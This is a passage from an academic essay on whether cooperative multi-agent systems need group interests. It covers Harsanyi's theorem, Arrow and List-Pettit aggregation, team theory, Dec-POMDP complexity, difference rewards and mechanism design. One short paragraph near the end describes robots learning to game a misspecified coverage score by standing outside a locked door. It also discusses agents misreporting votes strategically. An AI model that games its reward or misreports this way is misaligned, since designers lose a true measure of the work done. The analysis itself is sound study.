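The term for two coconuts is zero, so the group utility of the apple and the strawberry together is the sum of their group utilities apart. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, and the group has to follow her preferences. She regards an apple as exactly as good as a chance $a$ of a banana, so $W(\text{apple, coconut}) = aw$, where $w$ is the group utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. In the same way, $W(\text{coconut, strawberry}) = sv$, where $v$ is the group utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. Hence

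$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = aw + sv.$$

The conditions require only that the weights $w$ and $v$ be positive and, on this scale, add up to 1. Someone still has to decide how much Ann's banana counts against Bob's. For a team of robots, the designer can decide this when writing the utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto condition as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on what is good for individuals. They quote Harsanyi's phrase for what it leaves out, "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values." Harsanyi thus excludes independent group interests by imposing a condition on the group's ranking, rather than by deriving their absence from the fact that the members maximise.

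### Sums of utilities and sums of self-interests

Two rescue robots have found survivors and need to bring the location back to base. Each robot's utility is 1 if that robot gets back and 0 otherwise. If they travel together, either both get back or neither does, with equal probability. If they take separate routes, exactly one gets back, and each is equally likely to be the one.

Each robot is indifferent between the plans, so Harsanyi's Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too. The expected sum of utilities is 1 either way. But only one robot needs to deliver the location to base. Delivery is certain if the robots separate and has only an even chance if they stay together, so the designer has good reason to prefer separate routes. If staying together gave each robot a 51 per cent chance of returning, both robots would prefer it, but the designer would still want them to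 separate.

The designer's ranking of outcomes depends only on which robots return, so it is a function of the robots' utilities. It is not a weighted sum of them, because a second returning robot adds no value for the designer. The ranking also conflicts with the Pareto condition when the robots face a risk. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not cover every group ranking one might reasonably call an aggregate.

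Each robot could instead have a utility of 1 if the location reaches base, no matter who brings it. Both would then prefer separate routes, where the expected sum of their utilities is 2, to travelling together, where it is 1. All of Harsanyi's conditions would hold and the group's utility would be a sum, although each robot would value its own return only as a way of getting the location to base. The theorem applies whatever the utilities represent, so the utilities it adds up need not be self-interested.

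Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves describes an objection by Sen and the economist John Weymark. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences over lotteries, and they need not measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose Ann is very cautious and prefers 4 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Her utility for 4 units is then more than half her utility for 10, although 4 is less than half of 10, so adding up such utilities would not be the same as adding up well-being.

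Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" had so precise a meaning before decision theory. If earlier utilitarians had no settled way of saying that one gain was twice as large as another, Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. Greaves calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". The designer of the rescue robots can ignore it, because the robots' utilities aren't meant to measure well-being. But the designer of programs that bargain for people has to address it, because those people may care whether the program adds up their welfare or only numbers that fit their attitudes to risk.

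### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying the expected-utility axioms to the group. Epstein and Segal retell his example. A government has one indivisible good to allocate between two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A outright, which produces the utilities $(1, 0)$, or it can toss a coin, which produces $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ with equal probability.

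If the government gives both people equal weight, it is indifferent between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. By the independence axiom, replacing one of these with the other inside a lottery makes no difference, so the government must rank the coin toss equal to giving A the good outright. The sum of utilities also ranks them equally, since the total is 1 however the coin falls. Yet many people would think the toss better because it gives B a fair chance. The Pareto condition does not rank the two options, since A does better with the outright award and B does better with the toss.

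Epstein and Segal drop the independence axiom for the group and assume instead that when the group is indifferent between two options that the members disagree about, it prefers an even chance of either. With some further conditions, they derive a group utility that contains products of the members' expected utilities as well as the utilities themselves. A simple example of this kind is

$$W = U_A + U_B + U_A U_B,$$

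where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the expected utilities of A and B. The outright award is worth $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of one half, so it is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 1.25$. A biased lottery that gives one of them a two-thirds chance is worth about 1.22, less than the fair toss and more than the award.

This function is still an aggregate. Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition and point out that it makes the group's ranking depend only on the members' welfare. If Diamond is right, the group interest need not be a sum of individual utilities, but it may still be a function of them.

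Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axioms that bind an individual also bind society. Epstein and Segal report his argument that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but defend their own assumption against them. Their type of formula has some strange consequences. In the example above, the group would rather toss a coin for a good worth 0.83 to the winner than award a good worth 1 outright. If A wins the toss, handing the good to A is again worth 1 and another toss is worth 1.25, so a group that reapplied the formula after each toss would never hand anything over.

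Someone who wants to sum individual utilities and still prefer a fair coin toss to giving the good directly to A can include the value of a fair chance in the members' utilities. If getting the good is worth 1, losing a fair toss is worth 0.2 and being passed over is worth 0, the toss yields a total of 1.2 and the direct award yields 1. Losing a fair toss and never having a chance are then different outcomes for B, even though A gets the good in both. Whether agents have such a utility depends on what they are for. Two robots with the same owner and one charging dock have no claim to a fair chance at the dock. If they have different owners, the owner of the robot that never gets the dock has a real complaint.

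### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's sum requires numbers that measure how strongly each member prefers one outcome to another. Arrow considered rankings alone and proved that, with at least three outcomes and a finite group of at least two members, no rule for forming a group ranking can meet four conditions together. The rule must produce a complete and transitive group ranking from any combination of complete and transitive individual rankings. It must respect the Pareto principle. The group's ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how the members rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And no member may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails to produce a transitive ranking if one member ranks three outcomes $x, y, z$, another ranks them $y, z, x$, and a third ranks them $z, x, y$. Majorities of two to one then prefer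 $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, joins many others in thinking that Arrow should not have imposed independence on every ethical method of aggregation, and blames the unreflective use of logical positivism in economics for that requirement. A designer who can write comparable numbers into every agent can escape the theorem by using a weighted sum. The sum always gives a transitive ranking, but it violates independence because it depends on how strongly members prefer $x$ to $y$, not only on which they prefer. Arrow's theorem therefore seriously limits a group that knows only its members' rankings, but it doesn't show that a group needs an interest from a source other than its members' interests.

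### Group rankings that override everyone

A group interest that is not a function of the members' utilities would be a clearer exception to Stirling's premise. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that ranking outcomes by such an interest violates the Pareto principle. They call a method of ranking outcomes non-welfarist if it gives weight to anything besides individuals' utilities, such as the principle that punishment should fit the crime. If two legal systems give everyone the same utility, but punishments always fit the crime in one and never do in the other, someone who holds this principle will not be indifferent between them.

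To prove this, let $F$ be the number the group assigns to each outcome, and suppose that $F$ does not depend only on utilities. Then there are outcomes $x$ and $y$ that give every member the same utility, while $F(x) > F(y)$. Suppose also that every member wants more of some good, and that $F$ is continuous in this good, meaning that a small enough change in its amount changes $F$ by as little as one likes. Let $y'$ be $y$ with a little more of the good for everyone. Every member prefers $y'$ to $x$, but if the addition is small enough, $F(y')$ is still below $F(x)$, so the group ranks $x$ above $y'$.

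In a simple example, two robots search a building, and each has a utility equal to the hours of charge it has left. The designer ranks plans by the total hours left, plus 2 if the team has searched every room. If each robot ends with 5 hours, a complete search scores 12 and an incomplete search scores 10. If skipping a room leaves each robot with 5.5 hours, the incomplete search scores 11. Both robots then prefer to skip the room, but the designer still ranks the complete search higher.

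Critics of the proof have mostly attacked its assumptions. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) objects that the result covers only non-welfarist theories that meet independence and continuity conditions. A ranking without continuity can avoid the conflict. Suppose the designer ranks plans by total charge and considers completeness only when two plans leave exactly the same total. Completeness then still matters, but the ranking never opposes a unanimous preference. However, even a tiny amount of extra charge outweighs an unsearched room. Woo (2018) also finds the continuity assumption problematic, but argues that a weaker one is enough for the result. Woo's assumption prevents a small error from becoming a large one in the group's evaluation.

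Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang made a different objection in 2003. They accepted the result for a society with one fixed set of individual utilities, but pointed out that social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" for the stronger claim that the same function of utilities should apply whatever utilities people have. They added that ruling out different functions for different societies requires further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title as their original article, agreed but thought the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles of fairness they had in mind already give weight to things other than utilities within a single society.

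The point does matter to a designer, who often builds several teams and chooses the utilities for each. A designer could weight all robots equally in a delivery team but give more weight to the robot with the medical kit in a rescue team. Within each team, the group's ranking would still depend only on the members' utilities, but the choice of aggregation function would depend on something else, such as the team's purpose.

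The designer of the searching robots also has less reason than a government to worry about overriding everyone. If a policy leaves every citizen worse off in their own judgment, it is hard to say who it is good for. But if two robots would both rather save their batteries than search the last room, the designer has good enough reason to override them, because there may be people in that room. The robots' preferences are part of the design and do not determine its purpose. This changes when programs represent people, because overriding the unanimous preferences of buying and selling programs may leave all of their owners worse off.

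There is still a practical difficulty, because a robot that maximises its remaining charge has no reason to search the last room. The designer can remove the conflict by dividing the value of a complete search between the robots. If each gets 1 for a complete search in addition to its hours of charge, the complete search is worth 6 to each and skipping the room is worth 5.5. Both now prefer the complete search. The sums are 12 and 11, the same scores that the designer assigned before. This works for any group term $G$ added to a sum of utilities. If there are $n$ members and each receives $G/n$, then

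$$\sum_i \left(u_i + \frac{G}{n}\right) = \sum_i u_i + G.$$

The group's ranking is now an aggregate of the members' utilities and can't conflict with a unanimous preference. Stirling's premise is therefore mathematically true of this team, but the team's interest did not originate in its members, because the designer derived their utilities from the group's goal. As Hi-Lo shows, the members may also agree on the best plan and still not carry it out.

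Stirling can't use the designer's original ranking as an example of the group interest he wants, because it comes from outside the group. In his later work he combines conditional utilities by a product rule, so the group's ranking still comes from the members.

### Voting on connected propositions

Groups also have to combine judgments about what is true. Suppose three robots must decide whether a route to some survivors is open. The route is open only if the bridge will hold ($p$) and the road beyond it is clear ($q$). Each robot has its own sensors and votes on $p$, on $q$, and on whether the route is open.

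| | Bridge will hold ($p$) | Road is clear ($q$) | Route is open ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot B | Yes | No | No |
| Robot C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every robot is consistent, but the majority judgments are not. Two robots out of three accept that the bridge will hold, two out of three accept that the road is clear, and two out of three deny that both are true. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, gives the conditions of their theorem:

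- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: all members' judgments have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

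No rule meets all four conditions when the propositions are logically connected in this way. Majority voting on each proposition meets every condition except collective rationality. A group therefore cannot guarantee that its judgments will be consistent if it follows its majority on every proposition.

List and Pettit consider giving up each condition in turn. With $k$ propositions, a group can avoid inconsistency by accepting or rejecting a proposition only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members agree. For three propositions and three robots this means unanimity, so the robots in the table would reach no judgment on any proposition. Majority judgments are also always consistent if members' views line up along a single spectrum, but List and Pettit see no good reason to expect this, even after discussion. Giving some members more weight would also help, but they reject this because it is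 undemocratic and the group would lose information that its members hold.

The remaining condition is systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the group takes majority votes on $p$ and $q$ and accepts whatever follows, so the robots conclude that the route is open. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote on whether the route is open and conclude that it isn't. They must then reject $p$ or $q$ to stay consistent, and they need another rule to decide which. A third procedure picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes. In this example, three sets tie, each contradicting four of the nine votes: one accepts all three propositions, one rejects only those about the bridge and the route, and one rejects only those about the road and the route.

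The premise-based procedure can produce a judgment that no member accepts. Moen reports an example of Pettit's with three premises. Suppose the route is open if and only if the bridge will hold, the road is clear and the tunnel is dry. If each of three robots doubts a different premise, every robot thinks the route is closed. Yet each premise has a majority of two to one, so the group concludes that the route is open.

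The group can be sensible to accept the route even though every robot rejects it. Assume that each robot is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each premise had a prior probability of 50 per cent. A robot using only its own sensors gives the route a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.128$ of being open. Once the votes are pooled, each premise has a two-to-one majority and is 80 per cent likely to be true, so the route is open with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. Each robot was right to reject the route on its own evidence, but the group is slightly more likely to be right than wrong in accepting it.

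The group's judgment is still an aggregate, since a rule computes it from the members' votes, but no member held that judgment beforehand. Aggregation can therefore produce something new, so the fact that a group's view is an aggregate doesn't show that it lacks anything.

### Whether such a group is an agent

List and Pettit go further and think that some groups are agents in their own right, a view that Moen calls group-agent realism. They hold this view without supposing that a group is anything more than individuals organised in a certain way. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count a system as an agent if the best way to interpret its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. A group that corrects inconsistent majorities may fit this description. Two groups whose members hold identical views can also reach different conclusions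 if one uses a premise-based procedure and the other a conclusion-based one, so the members' views alone are not enough to predict what either group will conclude. Group agency differs from a joint intention, which members hold together without forming a further agent.

Moen objects that members may vote strategically. In the table, Robot B thinks that the bridge will hold and that the route is closed. Suppose B cares only that the group reach the conclusion B believes is right. Under the premise-based procedure, B can vote that the bridge will not hold, contrary to its belief. The majority then rejects that premise, and the group concludes that the route is closed. A conclusion-based procedure would have produced the same result with B voting sincerely. If the members care most about the premises instead, they can misreport their view of the conclusion to protect the premises. Moen infers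 that the members' preferences determine what the group concludes, whatever procedure it has adopted, and that we should explain the result by looking at the members.

Strategic voting can also lead a group to accept a claim that all its members believe is false. In another of Moen's examples, the members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but most of them oppose a policy to reduce emissions. These opponents vote against that premise so that the party has a consistent case for rejecting the policy. Moen thinks this makes it hard to treat the party as an agent that forms its beliefs from evidence. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a social ethos in which members approve of honest voting, but Moen doubts that groups can rely on such an ethos.

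A designer, unlike a party leader, can program the robots to report what their sensors detect. The group's conclusion then depends on the procedure, as List and Pettit say it should. Moen's objection is stronger when the voting agents choose their reports to maximise their own utility, or when they represent owners who want different conclusions. Even then, a shared goal may be enough to keep the reports honest. If all three robots want the group to be right about the route and understand how reliable their sensors are, B has no reason to lie, because the pooled votes are better evidence than its own vote.

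Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups have intentions but denies that these are always rational in the way an individual's are. We can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing anything about the person's brain. A group can speak only through a spokesperson, who can find out what it intends only from its members' attitudes and the rule that combines them. Flanagan concludes that any group intention we can identify must follow from members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit suggest that groups that want to reflect on their inconsistencies take a provisional vote and then vote on which judgment to revise, but Flanagan argues that this procedure, as they describe it, is another such rule.

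If group intentions must follow rules, and the rules people use sometimes produce inconsistent results, some group intentions will not fit the group's beliefs. Flanagan thinks we already accept this about courts. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), a majority of the United States Supreme Court voted for a result that the majority view on the separate legal questions did not support. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers nevertheless treat such a result as the court's decision. Flanagan would hold groups to a lower standard than individuals, requiring their preferences to be transitive but not requiring their intentions to follow from their beliefs.

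An artificial team meets Flanagan's condition because its designer wrote the rule and can work out the team's judgment from the votes. The designer can also keep the judgments consistent by choosing a premise-based rule. Flanagan would say that the team is then consistent but not rational, because no one has reflected on which judgment to revise. A team that only has to decide whether to cross a bridge may need only consistency and accuracy.

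Shubik warns against inferring what a group wants from what it chooses. The majority that prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$ can choose from any pair, but its choices don't fit any ranking of the three outcomes. If we inferred the group's wants from these choices, we would have to say that it wants $x$ more than $z$ and $z$ more than $x$. List and Pettit can reply that they ascribe attitudes only to groups organised to avoid such inconsistency. That is fair for judgments, where a group can adopt a procedure and keep to it. It gives less support to the idea that the group has an interest of its own, because a consistent set of judgments about bridges and roads doesn't imply that reaching the survivors is good for the team.

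When the designer of the searching robots requires a complete search, the designer (or the rescue service) is the one who wants it. Setting this goal for the team doesn't ensure that the team will pursue it, because only the robots can search the rooms, and each still needs a rule for choosing which room to enter.

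## Building cooperation from individual maximisers

Stirling's remaining premises are that cooperative societies need group interests of another kind, and that a society will lack whatever its agents' model lacks. A designer can use the second premise against him, because if the model determines what the agents do, the designer can put the group's goal into it. Each agent still maximises its own utility, which is now the group's score.

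### One payoff for every agent

The simplest way to get individual maximisers to cooperate is to give every agent the same utility, $u_1 = \dots = u_n = G$, which makes the interaction a common-payoff game like Hi-Lo. Any profile with the highest possible $G$ is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise $G$.

The economist Jacob Marschak began studying organisations in this way in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner developed the work into the theory of teams. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. The theory's main questions are who should know what, who should decide what, and which decision rules are best given those choices.

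A group's common interest need not be the sum of what its members want. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) treats the team's payoff as the preferences of the organisation's head. The employees either share these preferences or act as if they did, and the payoff need not reflect what they want for themselves. Similarly, a rescue team's payoff represents the preferences of its designer.

The team's score need not divide into individual contributions either. *COSAC* (2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of four actions, and the team gets 1 if the choices have the same parity (both odd or both even) and −1 otherwise. Suppose this score were a sum $f(a_1) + g(a_2)$. Adding the scores for two odd choices and two even choices gives

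$$f(\text{odd}) + g(\text{odd}) + f(\text{even}) + g(\text{even}) = 2.$$

Adding the scores for the two mixed pairs gives the same four terms, but they now total −2, so no such sum exists. An individual maximiser can still have this goal as its utility, even though the goal concerns only how the two actions fit together.

Team theory can measure how much communication is worth to a team. In a small example, a survivor is equally likely to be under a heavy beam at site A or site B, and two robots can lift the beam only together. Each robot's sensor indicates the right site 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The team scores 1 if both robots go to the survivor's site and 0 otherwise. If the robots cannot communicate, each has four possible rules: always go to A, always go to B, follow its sensor, or do the opposite. They do best when both follow their sensors, which succeeds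 with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If Robot 1 can send its reading to Robot 2 and both act on it, they succeed with probability 0.8. The message is therefore worth 0.16, and a radio is worth buying if it costs less than that on the same scale. Sending Robot 2's reading as well adds nothing, because the robots have only an even chance when the sensors disagree, and $0.64 + 0.32 \times \tfrac12$ is again 0.8.

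Without the radio, both robots going to A every time is also an equilibrium, although it succeeds only half the time. If Robot 2 always goes to A, Robot 1 gains nothing by going to B, even when its sensor points there. The designer can avoid this outcome by working out the best pair of rules in advance and installing one in each robot, so that the robots never have to choose between equilibria.

This is a strong reply to Stirling, since a society of individual maximisers can pursue a group goal as well as its information allows. But the designer, not the best-reply rule, selected the plan, by comparing pairs of rules to find the best pair for the team. The robots' maximising only ensures that neither has a reason to deviate from its part of the plan.

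### Computing the joint plan

Robots usually act many times, and what they do affects what they observe next. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define a model for such teams, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, including a starting state;
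- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- a single reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations.

An agent's policy specifies an action for every possible history of that agent's own observations. The designer looks for the combination of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

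The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of actions a robot takes. In the beam example, each robot chooses between two actions once, after one of two readings, so it has four policies. If it acts five times and gets a new reading before each action, it can have 62 histories of readings and so has $2^{62}$ policies. The pair has $2^{124}$ joint policies, or about $2 \times 10^{37}$.

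Bernstein and colleagues prove that no method avoids this growth in general. A single agent that sees the whole state can plan in polynomial time, meaning that planning time grows only as a power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe but have not proved that no polynomial-time method can solve it. With two or more agents in a Dec-POMDP, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which proves that no polynomial-time method exists. Any exact method will probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

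The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. Two agents each see one randomly chosen square of an enormous grid and must pick a tile for it, without knowing which square the other sees. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together, or if both agents see the same square and pick different tiles. The agents are certain never to lose a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Finding a perfect plan for the team is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

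Some teams are easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose observations together reveal the full state, and whose actions don't affect one another's movements or observations. Two robots searching separate wings of a building might be like this. The problem is then NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. If the team also has a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, planning takes only polynomial time. Adding goal states without independence between the agents does not make planning easier.

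This difficulty arises because the agents have different information, so a designer who gives them a rule of choice other than individual rationality will still face it if the team has to perform equally well. Accepting a good enough plan does not remove it in general either, because the problem that Bernstein and colleagues classify is whether any plan reaches a given total. A low enough total is easy to reach.

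### Rewarding agents for what they change

Designers often use reinforcement learning instead, in which agents learn their policies by trial and error. A shared score can make learning slow because an agent can't easily tell how its own action affected the score, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose 100 robots each add 0 or 1 to a shared score, and one robot is trying to learn which of its two actions adds the 1. If the others choose at random, their total has a standard deviation of about 5. The robot needs to try each action about 200 times before the 1-point difference is twice the standard error. With 10,000 robots, it needs about 20,000 trials of each action.

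David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, proposed giving each agent a difference reward. In its simplest form, this is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent:

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a null action that removes agent $i$ from the system. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent changes its action and nobody else does, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group's score. In the example with 100 robots, the other robots' contributions cancel, and one trial of each action is enough.

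Three robots and two sites show how this works. The score is the number of sites with at least one robot.

| Positions | Score | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward | Robot 3's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at site A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots 1 and 2 at A, Robot 3 at B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all three robots are at A, removing any one of them leaves A covered, so each robot's reward is 0. If one moves to B, it earns 1, because B would be empty without it. If every robot received the group score instead, Robots 1 and 2 would go from a reward of 1 to 2 when Robot 3 moved, and might attribute the increase to their own actions. If each robot received 1 for standing at any site, none would have a reason to move.

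Under the difference reward, each robot earns 1 for moving if the others stay, but the reward doesn't specify which robot should move. If all three move at once, they all end up at B and the score is still 1. If each keeps choosing a site at random, all three end up at the same site a quarter of the time. The six ways of splitting the robots between the sites are all equilibria with the highest score, and the robots have to settle on one.

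In other problems, some equilibria are worse than others. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that when every agent is doing its best given the others' actions, no single agent can raise the group's score by changing its action, but two agents changing together might. An agent's difference reward rises or falls with the group's score when that agent alone changes its action, so difference rewards leave the common-payoff game's equilibria unchanged, including the one in Hi-Lo where both players choose Low.

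They do make learning easier. Tumer and Wolpert tested agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a combined instrument. The goal was to choose devices whose errors cancelled out. Agents that received the shared score learned poorly and did worse than a simple search. The best results came from a variant that subtracts the average score over the agent's possible actions instead of the score without the agent. With 1,000 agents, its error was as little as a twentieth of the search's.

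Moghaddasi (2026) tested difference rewards more recently in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight simulated units (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The simulator can replay any step with the same random events but without one unit's firefighting, which gives that unit's exact difference reward for the step. Moghaddasi changed only the reward, not the learning algorithm. The average burn score, where lower is better, was 26.6 per cent with a shared reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better than the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed. They also did better than a reward for treating cells on or next to the fire.

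Most real systems can't replay events like this, so designers train a neural network to estimate what would have happened. The network in Moghaddasi's experiment, called a critic, predicts the team's return for each action an agent might take. Agents that learned from the critic's estimates of their credit did no better than agents with a shared reward. Four critics predicted the team's return well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but their estimates of individual credit were 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. The return depends heavily on luck and on the other units, so a critic can predict it well and still badly misjudge what one action contributes. Even 256 replays per action did not establish which of an agent's actions were better.

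Difference rewards also work less well when agents are useful only together. Suppose three robots are near the heavy beam, which takes two to lift. If all three lift, removing one makes no difference, so each gets 0. If one robot goes to the beam alone, the team scores 0 with or without it, so it also gets 0 and learns nothing about the value of being there. Moghaddasi describes a remedy by Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2016) that adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the score changes. With one copy beside it, the lone robot could lift the beam, so it gets a reward for going there.

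Researchers have begun to train teams of language models in a similar way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) bases each model's reward on how the joint result changes when that model is removed and the others stay fixed. This takes only a few extra evaluations, far fewer than methods that average over many subsets of the team.

Better credit assignment does not correct a faulty score. If the designer counts a site as covered whenever a robot is within five metres of it, a robot can earn its reward by standing outside a locked door. It will quickly learn to do so under the difference reward, because standing there raises the score. Stirling's last premise is right in this case, since the designer left out something that mattered and the agents' behaviour lacks it too. But this is a reason to specify the goal better rather than change the agents'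 rule of choice, because an agent that follows a different rule can also stop outside the door if its instructions define success by distance.

### Agents with different owners

When agents work for different owners, as buying and selling programs do, no single designer can write a common goal into all of them. Sometimes an outside party can still choose the rules for how they interact, a task called mechanism design.

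Groves begins with a company whose managers know things that its head does not. The simplest scheme pays managers only for making the right decision, but the head would have to know what that decision was. Profit sharing gives each manager a fixed salary plus a share of the company's payoff. The head needs to know less, but everyone loses when one manager makes a mistake. If managers instead keep only their own division's profits, one may gain by lying to the head to get more resources.

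Groves proposes paying each manager the division's own profit plus the profits the head expects the other divisions to make, given all the managers' reports. The head can then subtract a fixed charge. A manager paid the whole company's expected profit has no reason to mislead the head about how to maximise it. Groves proves that honest reporting and the best decisions then form an equilibrium, provided that the divisions affect one another only through the head's decisions and their circumstances are independent.

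The same idea works for agents with different owners. Suppose two firms' robots share a charging dock, and an hour there is worth 5 to firm A and 8 to firm B. The building's manager wants to give the dock to the firm that values it more, but only each firm knows its own value. Each firm receives the value of its own use of the dock, plus the value the other firm reports for any use it gets, minus the value the other firm reports for the use it would get if the first firm were absent. If both are honest, B gets the dock and ends up with $8 + 0 - 5 = 3$, while A ends up with $0 + 8 - 8 = 0$. If A claims a value of 9, it gets the dock but ends up with $5 + 0 - 8 = -3$. Each firm's payoff has the form of a difference reward, the total for everyone minus the total without that firm.

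The firms can still collude. If B offers A a payment of 1 to report a value of zero, B gets the dock without charge and keeps 7 instead of 3, and A gets 1 instead of nothing. There are also bad equilibria. If A reports 10 and B reports 0, the dock goes to A, which values it less, and neither firm gains by changing its report alone. The manager must also have the authority to allocate the dock and collect payments. The group interest here is a sum of the owners' separate interests, which Stirling finds insufficient, but it is hard to see what other group interest the manager could impose on two firms that merely share a dock.

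Agents can also change their own incentives by making a binding contract. Suppose the two prisoners agree that whoever confesses will pay the other $1.50. If both confess, the payments cancel.

| With the contract | $X_2$ stays silent | $X_2$ confesses |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ stays silent | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| $X_1$ confesses | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each prisoner now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Both also have a selfish reason to sign, because they would otherwise confess and get 2. The same payment works in Hi-Lo if the players agree that anyone who chooses Low must pay it. Choosing High then brings at least 1.5, while choosing Low brings at most 1.

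In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove a much more general result for selfish learning agents. In games that unfold over time and where every agent observes everything, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. In such an equilibrium, the agents' plans remain best replies after any possible history, so nobody relies on threats they would not carry out. This is stronger than showing that a good equilibrium exists, because it also rules out bad ones. In practice, however, the agents had difficulty learning to use contracts, and Christoffersen and colleagues had to develop a special training method. A contract also needs someone to enforce it and some way to verify what each party did.

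### Repeated play

If agents expect to meet again, they may not need an enforcer. Suppose the prisoners play their game repeatedly and value a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now. The discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and can also represent the probability of another round. Each prisoner stays silent until someone confesses, then confesses in every later round.

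Silence brings 3 in every round. A prisoner who confesses gets 4 at once and 2 in every later round, so staying silent is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac12$. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the condition in a general form, $r + \delta \ge 1$. Here $r$ is the payoff for mutual silence on a scale where mutual confession is 0 and confessing alone is 1, which makes it one half in this game. If the payoff for confessing alone rises from 4 to 10, $\delta$ must be at least seven eighths. The threat is credible because confessing for ever is a best reply to another player who does the same.

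Neither prisoner cares about the other or about the pair, and their utilities are unchanged. Stirling's view that cooperation requires group interests of another kind is therefore too strong as a general claim. He could reply that this is only a truce between selfish agents, lasting only as long as the threat of retaliation. That may be all the owners of two trading programs want. But a rescue team whose members helped one another only under such a threat would be less reliable, especially on its last mission, when no later retaliation is possible.

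*Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) notes that if the prisoner's dilemma is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to confess in every round. A prisoner who knows that round 100 is the last will confess in it, since no one can retaliate afterwards. What happens in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so the prisoner confesses in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

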